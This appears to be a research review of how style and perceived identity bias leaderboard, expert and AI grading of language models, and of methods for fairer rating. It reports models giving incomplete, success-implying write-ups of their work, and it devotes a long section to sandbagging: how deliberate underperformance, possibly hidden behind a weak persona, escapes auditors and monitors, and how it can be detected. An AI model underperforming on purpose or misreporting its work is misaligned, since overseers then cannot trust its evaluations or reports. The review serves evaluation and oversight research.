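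Style still gives voters a clue to a model's identity, though it is unknown how often they can identify a model this way. Voters also learn names during a conversation, because they see the names after voting and can then continue the chat with two new anonymous models, which both receive the earlier winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in a mid-2025 dataset came from these later rounds. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, found that two Gemini models did better in these rounds when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern.

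A similar advantage appeared in 2026, when Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which users pick a model by name, into anonymous comparisons. Models won more often than they otherwise would have when the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier answers. Users may have recognized a style they already liked, which would be an identity effect. A model may also write a better reply when the conversation so far resembles its own writing. The votes fit both explanations. Arena now corrects for this advantage, and for users' tendency in these chats to favor the answer on the left, with the same method it uses to correct for style.

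### How a leaderboard adjusts for style

The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, began with four features of an answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

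Here a and b are the two models' ratings, each z measures how far the answers differ on one feature, and each g is the weight of that feature. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

A computer fits all the ratings and weights to the votes at once. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, length gets a positive weight. The leaderboard then ranks models by the ratings a and b alone, which estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

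When Li and colleagues applied this in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the formula. An AI model classified each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Length had the largest weight (0.238), more than five times that of any other feature. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The weight for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 once the formula included length and formatting, so part of that advantage came from those features.

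The tone categories also mix tone with content. One example of a "very negative" answer correctly tells the user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The "negative" example lectures the user about the wording of an arithmetic riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, so voters could reject it for its tone or its error. This overlap may help explain why very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time.

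Arena still uses this method. Its ranking software, made public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits the extra terms for the style-adjusted leaderboards. Arena publishes rankings with and without the adjustment for text, user-uploaded images, web search and documents. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted version the default for search, after noticing that style affects search votes differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

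### What the adjustment removes and what it leaves

The adjustment can remove real quality along with style. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and the fitted weights attribute the whole lead to A's longer answers. The adjusted leaderboard then shows a tie. The votes could be the same whether A's extra text was padding, which would make the tie fair, or a worked explanation that helped people understand, which would mean A deserved its lead.

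Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give a similar example, in which a model reasons step by step and its answer becomes both longer and better. Refusals could also distort the weights, because they are short and probably lose most of their comparisons. That would raise the estimated value of length even if voters don't care about length, and a model that writes long answers for good reasons would then lose points for it. Li and colleagues say that settling this would take randomized trials in which researchers change the style themselves.

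The adjustment also covers only features that software can count or classify, and the standard version does not include hedges, confident wording or claims of expertise. Raters in earlier experiments overlooked more errors in assertive answers, so a high adjusted score could still reflect a confident manner.

The weights also do not measure identity effects. A voter may prefer a long answer because it seems to come from an expert, because it covers more of the topic, or because it seems to have taken more effort. Only the first reason clearly depends on a belief about the speaker.

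Developers can also tune a model to voters' tastes. The site's operator said that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is the model that dropped after the adjustment for tone and style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that private testing and selective reporting help companies overfit their models to the site. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several anonymous versions before a release. If one version wins because it sounds more impressive, the company has a reason to choose it. Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Those votes correct for a lucky result, but not for a preference that the later voters share.

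Such preferences can now affect rankings without a new vote. In July 2026, Arena began using reward models based on its past votes to rank some models, according to its *Product Changelog*.

### Professionals grading professional work

Experts who have an hour to grade should be harder to sway than visitors to a website. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested this kind of grading with tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, accounting and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, each with a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Seven AI models then attempted 220 of the tasks.

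Other experts in the same occupation were given the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled products and wrote detailed reasons for their rankings. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time.

The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content, so graders may still have recognized the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The paper gives no figure for how often graders guessed correctly.

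Recognizing AI work matters more on GDPval than on Arena, where both answers come from machines. GDPval compares a machine with a person, so a general dislike of machine writing would count against the machine in every comparison. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, evaluators choosing between equally good texts picked the one labeled human about 57% of the time. If GDPval's graders had recognized every AI product and reacted as strongly, a model as good as the professionals would have won only 43% of its comparisons. The real effect is probably smaller, because the experts had time to check the work and can't have recognized every AI product. Even so, a win rate a few points below 50% is weak evidence that a model is worse than a professional.

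Two experts who gave the same verdict counted as agreeing fully, and a tie from only one of them counted as half. On this measure agreement was moderate, at 70.8%, compared with 50% if both had flipped coins. High agreement wouldn't rule out an identity effect, because two graders who both recognize machine work and mark it down also agree. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders can more easily tell these models' work from a person's and seldom prefer it. However, either obvious faults or an obvious machine style would produce this pattern.

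One follow-up may not have been blind. The researchers asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing products were. In about 3% of the ratings, the experts chose "catastrophic", and in 23% they judged the model's work better than the human's after all. The paper describes these categories using the phrases "the model completion" and "the human completion". If the experts saw that wording, they knew which product came from the AI.

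Formatting also influenced the results. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to check its work, convert each page to an image and look for faults. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Most of this gain may be legitimate, since clean formatting is part of a professional document's quality. But the prompt also told the model to avoid emojis and unusual bullet points, which might have made its work harder to recognize as AI-generated.

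An AI judge is cheaper than an expert but has its own bias. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time and did worse on outputs from capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with self-preference. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the GDPval tasks with a Gemini judge, hid identifying material from it, and balanced the order of the two products. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%.

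### When a model describes its own work

Models often submit a finished task with a message about what they did. The prompt for GPT-5 in GDPval asked for a message of up to four sentences that mentioned any part the model couldn't complete, and for a final line stating its confidence from 0 to 100. The paper doesn't say whether graders saw that line. Such a message can mislead a grader by giving false information, or by making the model seem careful, so that the grader checks the rest less closely.

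Graders can catch a false claim when the evidence is in front of them. In GDPval, one reason experts gave for rejecting work from Gemini and Grok was that the models often promised files but didn't provide them.

Research results are harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after they accounted for its slower training and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

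Both models' write-ups implied success. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. In its working record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind those methods.

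Owen and Bye point out that these accounts weren't directly untrue. The problem was what the models omitted, so checking each sentence would have missed it. The researchers found it because they could compare the claims with the models' working records and a measured result. They did not test how people would have graded the write-ups alone, so the study shows that such accounts can be unreliable but doesn't measure how far they raise a score. Researchers could measure that by attaching either a modest or a boastful write-up to the same results and comparing the grades.

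*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also supports checking the underlying research materials as well as the write-up. It concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers can't be trusted by itself, and that reviewers who also considered those materials found three kinds of failure.

Evaluators can also watch what users do instead of asking their opinion. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by signals such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. These signals can still depend on what the agent says it did, because a user who believes a false report of success has little reason to try again. In October the site added an index of such false reports, along with unauthorized actions and false attribution.

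## Judging whether a model is underperforming on purpose

A low score on an ability test usually means the model can't do the task, but it can also mean the model held back. The paper *AI Sandbagging* defines this behavior, called sandbagging, as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". It matters most on tests of dangerous abilities, because developers use the results to decide how many safeguards a model needs. In the paper, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on such tests while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless abilities. Some models have also underperformed strategically without such a prompt, according to research by Meinke and others that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites.

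The amount of sandbagging is a difference:

underperformance = what the model could do − what it did

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below an ability that may be unknown. Evaluators see only the model's performance, so they have to estimate its ability, and their impression of the speaker could change that estimate. A persona can affect how competent a chatbot seems, so one that seems weak, young or unsure might lead evaluators to expect less and mistake deliberate failures for real inability.

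### How a low expectation hides a failure

In an invented illustration, an evaluator starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is sandbagging. A sandbagging model fails each test item 60% of the time. An honest model fails at some rate h, which depends on its ability. After one failure,

suspicion = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × h).

The suspicion rises to 0.03/0.125, or 24%, if the evaluator expects an honest model of this ability to fail 10% of the time, but stays at 5% if the evaluator expects it to fail 60% of the time. The table adds a middle case and is calculated on the assumption that repeated failures are independent.

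| Expected failure rate of an honest model | After one correct answer | After one failure | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 24% | 92% |
| 30% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the evaluator learns nothing about sandbagging from any number of right or wrong answers, because they expect an honest model to do equally well. Treating the answers as uninformative is correct if the model is weak, but a mistake if the evaluator estimated its ability from a childlike manner, which a chatbot can adopt on request, rather than from its record on other tests.

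Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and suspect an honest model of sandbagging. Suppose an honest model fails 60% of the time, but it seems so capable that the evaluator expects it to fail only 10% of the time. The model will fail three items in a row about 22% of the time, and when it does, the evaluator will be 92% sure that it is sandbagging.

### Models that play weaker characters

A persona can provide cover in this way only if the model performs at the character's level. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six to test whether they could do this. In one task, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet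 take into account that Maxi didn't see the move.

Over 1,296 trials, the models' answers generally became more accurate and their language more complex as the simulated child got older. But GPT-4 was often too accurate for the age it was simulating. In the chocolate task, it gave a high proportion of correct answers even when simulating a one-year-old. These tasks are famous in psychology, so the models may have learned from their training text how children of each age usually answer.

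Newer models play some characters poorly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that Norwegian pupils had taken. They prompted the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils averaged 69%, while the models averaged between 96% and 98.5%. Random guessing reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any model, and the more capable models were generally further from the pupils.

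*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* describes the same problem in conversations. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 sessions in which teachers practiced on simulated pupils, all chosen because the pupil had departed from its assigned profile at least once. Most often, the pupil showed knowledge or methods it should have lacked. The researchers then replayed some of these moments. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupil, went beyond the profile again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation.

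Unlike Balog and Bakken, Xu and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better at keeping to the assigned level. The profiles Xu and colleagues used listed what the pupil knew and misunderstood, whereas models in the reading test were asked only to imitate a typical student. A capable model may be better at following a detailed profile but still not know how often a typical child makes mistakes. The comparison also favors other models over GPT-5.3-chat, because GPT-5.3-chat had already failed at the moments that were replayed.

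Lapses in character can help an evaluator. If a model playing a ten-year-old solves a problem that is far too hard for a child, and the answer is hard to guess, the model's ability must be above the character's level. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of keeping such a character within its limits the "competence paradox".

None of these models was sandbagging, because the researchers had asked them to play a weaker character. But a test score would understate a model's ability whether it was sandbagging or playing a role as asked. Milička and colleagues did their study partly because they were concerned that a prompt giving a model a limited persona might keep people from using its full abilities.

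### How people explain errors

Even if a model plays its character perfectly, the hypothesis holds only if people also become less suspicious of its failures. Searches found no experiment that varied how competent a model seemed and measured whether people suspected it of holding back. The hypothesis is therefore untested, though research on related questions makes parts of it plausible.

People excuse some errors from speakers they expect to make them. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, played listeners odd sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Two men each recorded the sentences with and without a strong foreign accent. When they used the accent, listeners were about 10 percentage points more likely to assume the speaker meant the mother gave the candle *to* the daughter. Other listeners transcribed the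 sentences almost perfectly, so the first group had probably heard the words correctly and inferred a slip.

This generosity had limits. Listeners nearly always took "The ball kicked the girl" literally, whatever the accent, perhaps because no single small slip would produce that sentence. *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers* reports a similar pattern. Children were less inclined to hold verb agreement mistakes against a speaker with a foreign accent, but they still held more serious mistakes in word order against that speaker.

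If evaluators reason this way about AI, a childlike persona would excuse only mistakes a child would make. A chatbot that discussed fractions confidently but couldn't count to five would still seem odd. However, Gibson's listeners were working out what someone meant to say, and had no reason to wonder whether the speaker was making mistakes on purpose.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, examined whether people interpret an odd remark as deliberate. Their 59 participants read short exchanges in which, for example, one speaker said "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other replied "You ate so healthily!" Half believed the replies came from a person, and half believed they came from an AI companion. Participants attributed the odd replies to a misunderstanding 455 times when they thought an AI had written them and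 177 times when they thought a person had. They recognized irony 634 times in replies they attributed to an AI, compared with 842 times in those they attributed to a person.

People who think a speaker is a machine can be quicker to see a mistake and slower to see an intention. That could make sandbagging harder to notice, whatever persona the model has. But the experiment changed an identity label, not how competent the AI seemed, and findings about missed jokes may not apply to missed deception.

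A direct test would show evaluators the same right and wrong answers, written in either a childlike or an expert style, and ask how likely it is that the model could have done better. Some answers would have to come from models known to be holding back and others from honest ones. Otherwise, researchers could tell that the style had changed evaluators' suspicion, but not whether it had made that suspicion less accurate.

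### Auditors who expected too much

The best evidence on how well people detect sandbagging comes from a game at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and tried to make them hard to classify. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. They spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity.

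The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and caught one of the two that were, but judged the one they missed to be the only model fit to deploy. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then classified two correctly, but still suspected two of the three honest models.

These results don't establish a general success rate, since they come from one team auditing a handful of models that other experts had designed to mislead it. In an easier practice round, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The rules also rewarded high confidence, so the auditors probably overstated how sure they were.

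In one false alarm, an honest model appeared to be larger than the small model that the auditors used for comparison, but it had the same abilities. The auditors therefore expected more of it and grew suspicious when, for example, it repeated commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues say this "highlights the role of priors". The evaluator in the illustration makes the same mistake when an honest model fails more often than expected.

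This is a single case, with no second team that knew the model's real size. The misleading cue was the model's apparent size, not a persona. The case supports the idea that high expectations create suspicion, but it doesn't show that low expectations remove suspicion.

An AI tool that helped the auditors read transcripts was also too suspicious. A reader looking for deceit can see almost any score as deliberate. When another honest model scored 49.9% on difficult science questions, compared with 30% for the small comparison model, the tool suggested that the model had aimed for close to 50% to seem neither weak nor strong.

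### Methods that do not rely on impressions

An evaluator can avoid guessing a model's ability by comparing its performance under different conditions. *Propensities Please* tested a model on the same kind of data-analysis questions with two prompts, one containing only the task and the other adding that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities. If a model does much worse with the second prompt, its score with the first shows that it can do better. *Playing Dumb* describes a similar test, which presents the same question once in the style of an exam and once as a casual user might ask it.

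The same approach would work for a persona. If a childlike assistant answers far more questions correctly when it drops the character, its earlier failures don't reflect its ability. The comparison wouldn't show whether it was sandbagging or just playing its part. It would also miss a model that holds back equally in and out of character.

According to *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, checking whether a model behaves consistently across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging and falsely flagged 5% of honest cases. If 5% of models were sandbagging, as in the illustration, a model that failed this check would have a 41% chance of being one of them, which would justify investigating it further but not concluding that it was sandbagging.

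The below-chance test comes from clinical psychology, where it helps identify people faking a memory problem or other impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. This conclusion doesn't depend on how capable the person seems.

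*Below-Chance Blindness* found that small language models didn't avoid the right answers when told to underperform. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one of them instead tended to choose options in a particular position. A score at or above chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, though a score well below chance is strong evidence of it.

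Looking for patterns across many answers can reveal more than reading the mistakes one by one. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a model whose score they had deliberately lowered with one that was genuinely weaker. People sorted the models' reasoning errors into types, such as mistakes in calculation or comprehension. They agreed closely with one another but found the same mix of types in both models. Counting how often each model chose each answer letter distinguished the two models, though Gan and colleagues showed that this check can be defeated.

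Automating the judgment doesn't necessarily remove the influence of identity. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* tested detectors trained to tell deceptive text from honest text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the deceptive and honest examples came from different models, but only 2% when the same model had produced both. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. An AI monitor in the same research tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, so it would judge an honest but weak model most harshly. Bloom and Taylor, in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, also report that AI monitors reading a model's reasoning seemed to do worse on harder tasks.

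Some methods examine or alter the model itself. In the auditing game, measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to the sandbagging model that the auditors missed in the first phase, but the auditors had not trusted this evidence enough to act on it, partly because the measurements also produced false alarms. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* proposes making small random changes to a model's internal numbers. These changes normally make an honest model perform worse, but they can disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model hold back. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this, the best scores averaged 9% above the starting point on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4% above it where they weren't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

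Training worked best. After the researchers trained each sandbagging model on one correct example from a test, the model reached its full performance on that test. The auditors caught one of these models this way in the second phase. They ran out of time to try training on the task where the other model was underperforming, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points.

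The training also improved some honest models, including one by 10 points on the science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using the training to remove possible sandbagging instead of trying to identify which models are sandbagging. A developer checking whether a model is dangerous mainly needs to know what it can do, and can often find that out without knowing why it failed before.

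Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The method also needs a correct example to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

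## Rater protocols and the evidence that they work

Developers can try to keep a speaker's perceived identity from affecting ratings by hiding who wrote an answer, asking narrower questions, choosing or instructing raters differently, or correcting the ratings afterwards. Each method removes only part of the effect. Researchers have tested few of these methods on people who rate AI outputs, so much of the evidence comes from job interviews, school grading and content moderation.

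### Hiding labels and rewriting text

Hiding labels removes their effect on ratings, but not the effect of other cues to the speaker's identity. The evidence for hiding labels is direct, since labels changed people's ratings of identical texts in several experiments. In the Queneau experiment, Haverals and Martin hid the names and also made no mention of AI to the blind group, even in the instructions.

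People hired to rate a chatbot usually know that a machine wrote the answers, but their employer can still hide which model wrote each answer, which version is newer and which one the company hopes will win.

Rewriting every output in one style would also remove some cues. *ECHO* (2026) tested this on a program that links anonymous peer reviews to paper submissions by their style and content. After an AI paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information the program got from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content barely changed (1.12 to 1.09 bits). The program still ranked the right submission in its top ten 49.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% before the paraphrasing and 5.3% by chance.

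Raters can still recognize a source by its content after its answers are paraphrased. If a chatbot ends every health answer with advice to see a doctor, the paraphrased answers would still include that advice.

Rewriting can also change what the rater is supposed to judge. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives rules for removing signs of authorship from sentences in peer reviews. One set deletes the first person, hedges and emphatic adjectives. A stricter set also turns advice into statements, so a request to add a missing experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is missing. These rules suit researchers who want to know who contributed an idea, but deleting hedges from chatbot answers would keep raters from seeing whether a model had marked its guesses as uncertain.

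Neither study measured whether rewriting makes people's ratings fairer. It could make them less fair, since AI rewriting can turn hedged text into assertive text that readers find more credible. Rewriting is safer as a check on a sample of answers. One group of raters judges the originals, and another judges copies with uniform formatting and no greetings or compliments, but with every hedge intact. If a model's lead disappears when raters judge the copies, the lead depended on the features that the rewriting changed.

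### Rubrics and claim checks

A vague question leaves more room for raters' beliefs about the author to affect their ratings. David Quinn's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021) describes an experiment in which 1,549 American teachers graded the same account of a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade. In one version he called his brother Dashawn, which suggested a Black author, and in the other Connor, which suggested a white one.

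The teachers first graded the text on a seven-step scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of the steps. About 35% put the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then regraded the text with a four-step rubric that covered only how well the writer recounted an event. This time, about 37% gave each version one of the top two grades.

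Teachers always used the rubric second, and its scale had fewer steps, so its wording may not have closed the gap. If half the teachers saw each version, both gaps also have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the first is barely distinguishable from zero and the second could be as large as the first. Quinn also cites earlier research showing that rubrics make grading more consistent only if teachers learn how to use them.

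A narrow question about an AI output might be "Does the answer give the correct dose?" instead of "How good is this answer?" A rubric fails if it leaves out something important or includes a criterion such as "sounds professional", which leads raters to judge the speaker again.

The steps of a rating scale need testing too. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI raters agreed well on how far a comment called for violence, but the raters' use of the five responses showed that the steps did not work as an ordered scale. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this. The questionnaire's creators had found a similar problem with people's answers about genocide, and reduced that question to two options.

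Having raters check an answer's claims before they give it an overall score should reduce the effect of the speaker's supposed identity. The order matters because a rater who has already called an answer excellent may read its claims generously. A rating screen could list the claims, have the rater mark each as supported, contradicted or absent from a given source, and lock those marks before the rater gives an overall score.

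None of the studies here compared that order with the reverse, and the indirect evidence is modest. Raters of the news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed had a strict rule for accuracy. A summary that added anything to the article could score at most 5 out of 7. Agreement between raters was 0.50 for accuracy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower for coherence (0.31) but almost the same for overall quality (0.47).

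A claim check also fails when raters rush, as Hosking's raters probably did. It can miss omissions too, because it covers only the claims an answer makes. An expert can help by listing beforehand what a complete answer should contain.

### Expert and dialect-matched raters

Expertise probably helps only when it lets a rater check the content, as the lawyers could with legal answers. Developers should therefore choose raters who know the subject of the answers, rather than people with general experience of rating.

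Matching raters to a dialect addresses the risk that outsiders may misunderstand it, but doesn't necessarily remove prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) hypothesized that white and Black raters would differ in how offensive they found tweets in African American English, but found no significant difference (d = 0.14). By contrast, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same online comments as more offensive than every other racial group did. Hiring more Black raters could therefore change the ratings of some texts but not others.

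Annotators' beliefs may matter more than their race. In one experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes*, conservative annotators gave posts in African American English higher offensiveness ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the same research as showing that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. In that experiment, however, that link fell just short of statistical significance.

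A developer that wants raters who understand a dialect can test for that directly, for example by asking applicants to explain some messages written in it.

### Telling raters about a dialect

Raters sometimes judge a text better when they know more about its author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two large collections of tweets that annotators had labeled without such information. The annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" or "abusive", and software trained on the labels learned the pattern. One program wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

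The researchers then had new annotators label 1,351 tweets, with five people per tweet. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a sign of the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the average answers for tweets in African American English, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

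| What annotators received | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Likely dialect | 0.44 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Prompt to consider race | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The information made annotators more lenient, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them more accurate. The averages combine harmless and abusive tweets, and annotators may have excused both. Sap and colleagues also note that three quarters of the annotators were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

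Whether raters should be told a speaker's dialect depends on what they are judging. Raters checking a calculation don't need to know who is speaking, but those judging whether a message is offensive do, because some words are friendly within a community and insulting when outsiders use them. For chatbots, it is often most useful to explain the user's dialect, because a rater who misreads the user's question can't judge the answer.

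### Warnings and careless remarks

The best-known test of instructions to raters comes from the Accent Bias in Britain project. Levon and colleagues had 480 members of the public rate three candidates for a job at a law firm. One candidate spoke Received Pronunciation, one Estuary English and one Multicultural London English, and each answered one interview question. Before listening, five groups received one of these interventions, and a sixth received none:

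- a warning that accent bias exists
- a request to commit to ignoring irrelevant information, such as a candidate's accent
- a request to commit to a set of objective criteria
- notice that they would have to justify their decisions
- a reminder of the benefits of diversity.

Of the five interventions, the warning reduced the gap between Received Pronunciation and the other two accents most strongly and consistently. According to Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training*, the other four worked only for some listeners or some candidates, though none increased the bias. The recommended warning describes the research and asks interviewers to focus "on the knowledge and skills of the candidate, not their accent", all in four or five sentences.

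The project's report gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gap remained. If the six groups were equal, each had 80 people, and a comparison between two of them could reliably detect only a large change, of about 0.44 standard deviations in the accent gap across listeners. The ranking of the five interventions could therefore be due in large part to chance. The other four also began by making people aware of accent bias, so it is odd that they did worse. Either the additions weakened the warning, or the interventions differ less than the ranking suggests.

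The project's advice is for recruiters, but the test participants were members of the public. The lawyers and recruiters in its separate experiment had shown little bias, so there was little for a warning to correct. The result may apply better to online raters of AI outputs, who are also often members of the public, though they usually read text rather than hear voices.

A smaller gap in ratings also doesn't prove better judgment, because listeners could close it by adding a point to every candidate with a working-class accent, whatever the candidate said. The evidence for other warnings is mixed. A warning about poor sound and picture failed in video interviews. Another seemed to work for mild accents in Lev-Ari and Keysar's trivia experiments, but it came with other changes that may explain the result.

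If a sentence or two can reduce raters' bias, a careless remark might increase it. Reid and colleagues tested this in Montreal in 2019, according to *Searching for the “native” speaker* (Brown, Tusmagambet and colleagues, 2023). Before sixty listeners rated French speakers' English, the experimenter casually praised a French-speaking waiter's English, criticized it, or said nothing about it. Older listeners gave lower ratings after the criticism. Younger listeners gave higher ratings after either remark, as if they were making up for the criticism.

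Teachers of German also reacted in opposite directions in a follow-up by Reid and colleagues, *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*. After hearing complaints about students' German, non-native teachers rated learners higher on all five measures. Native speakers rated them lower on accent, ease of understanding and pronunciation, but higher on intonation and flow. The study had only 28 teachers, about seven for each combination of teacher background and comment.

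Brown and colleagues repeated the Montreal experiment online with the same recordings and a preregistered plan. Their 189 listeners came from 12 countries, and some heard a roughly 40-second recorded statement that praised or criticized people who speak English as a second language. Neither statement had a significant effect on any of the five measures, and listeners' age made no difference. The margins of error were about 40 points on a 1,000-point scale, so large shifts are unlikely but small ones remain possible.

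The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. A complaint from an experimenter in the room about a language dispute that the listeners live with may influence them more than a stranger's recording. Brown's listeners also answered questions about their social attitudes before rating, whereas the original listeners answered them afterwards.

The lesson for developers is to keep opinions about the models out of instructions and team chats, which costs nothing. Warning raters about a bias could also distort their ratings. Some raters who are told that people tend to favor confident answers may start marking those answers down. A developer can test for this by showing the warning to a random half of the raters and comparing the two groups' ratings.

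### Mixed orders and harsh raters

Raters compare each answer with the ones they have just seen. In Zheng and Samuel's experiments, the apparent effect of a face reversed between blocks but largely disappeared in mixed trials. Showing the models' answers in random order prevents raters from setting a different standard for each model and keeps fatigue from affecting one model more than another. Random order doesn't remove the effect of a cue that raters react to every time they see it.

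The simplest remedy for differences in severity is to have every rater score everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored proposals in 148 submissions from teams working with or without AI. The harshest rater's average was 3.05 and the most lenient rater's was 5.36. If the harshest rater had scored only the teams with AI and the most lenient only the others, the teams with AI would have seemed 2.3 points worse even if their proposals were equally good. Because all four scored every submission, their differences in severity affected both groups equally.

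A standard measure of agreement was close to zero for these raters because it counts differences in severity as disagreement. Yet their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they ranked the work somewhat similarly. Discarding the ratings because of the low agreement would have wasted useful data.

When there are too many outputs for every rater to score them all, a statistical model can estimate each rater's severity, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did for news summaries. This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If two groups score entirely different outputs, the model can't separate the effect of harsh raters from that of bad outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared outputs to connect all the raters.

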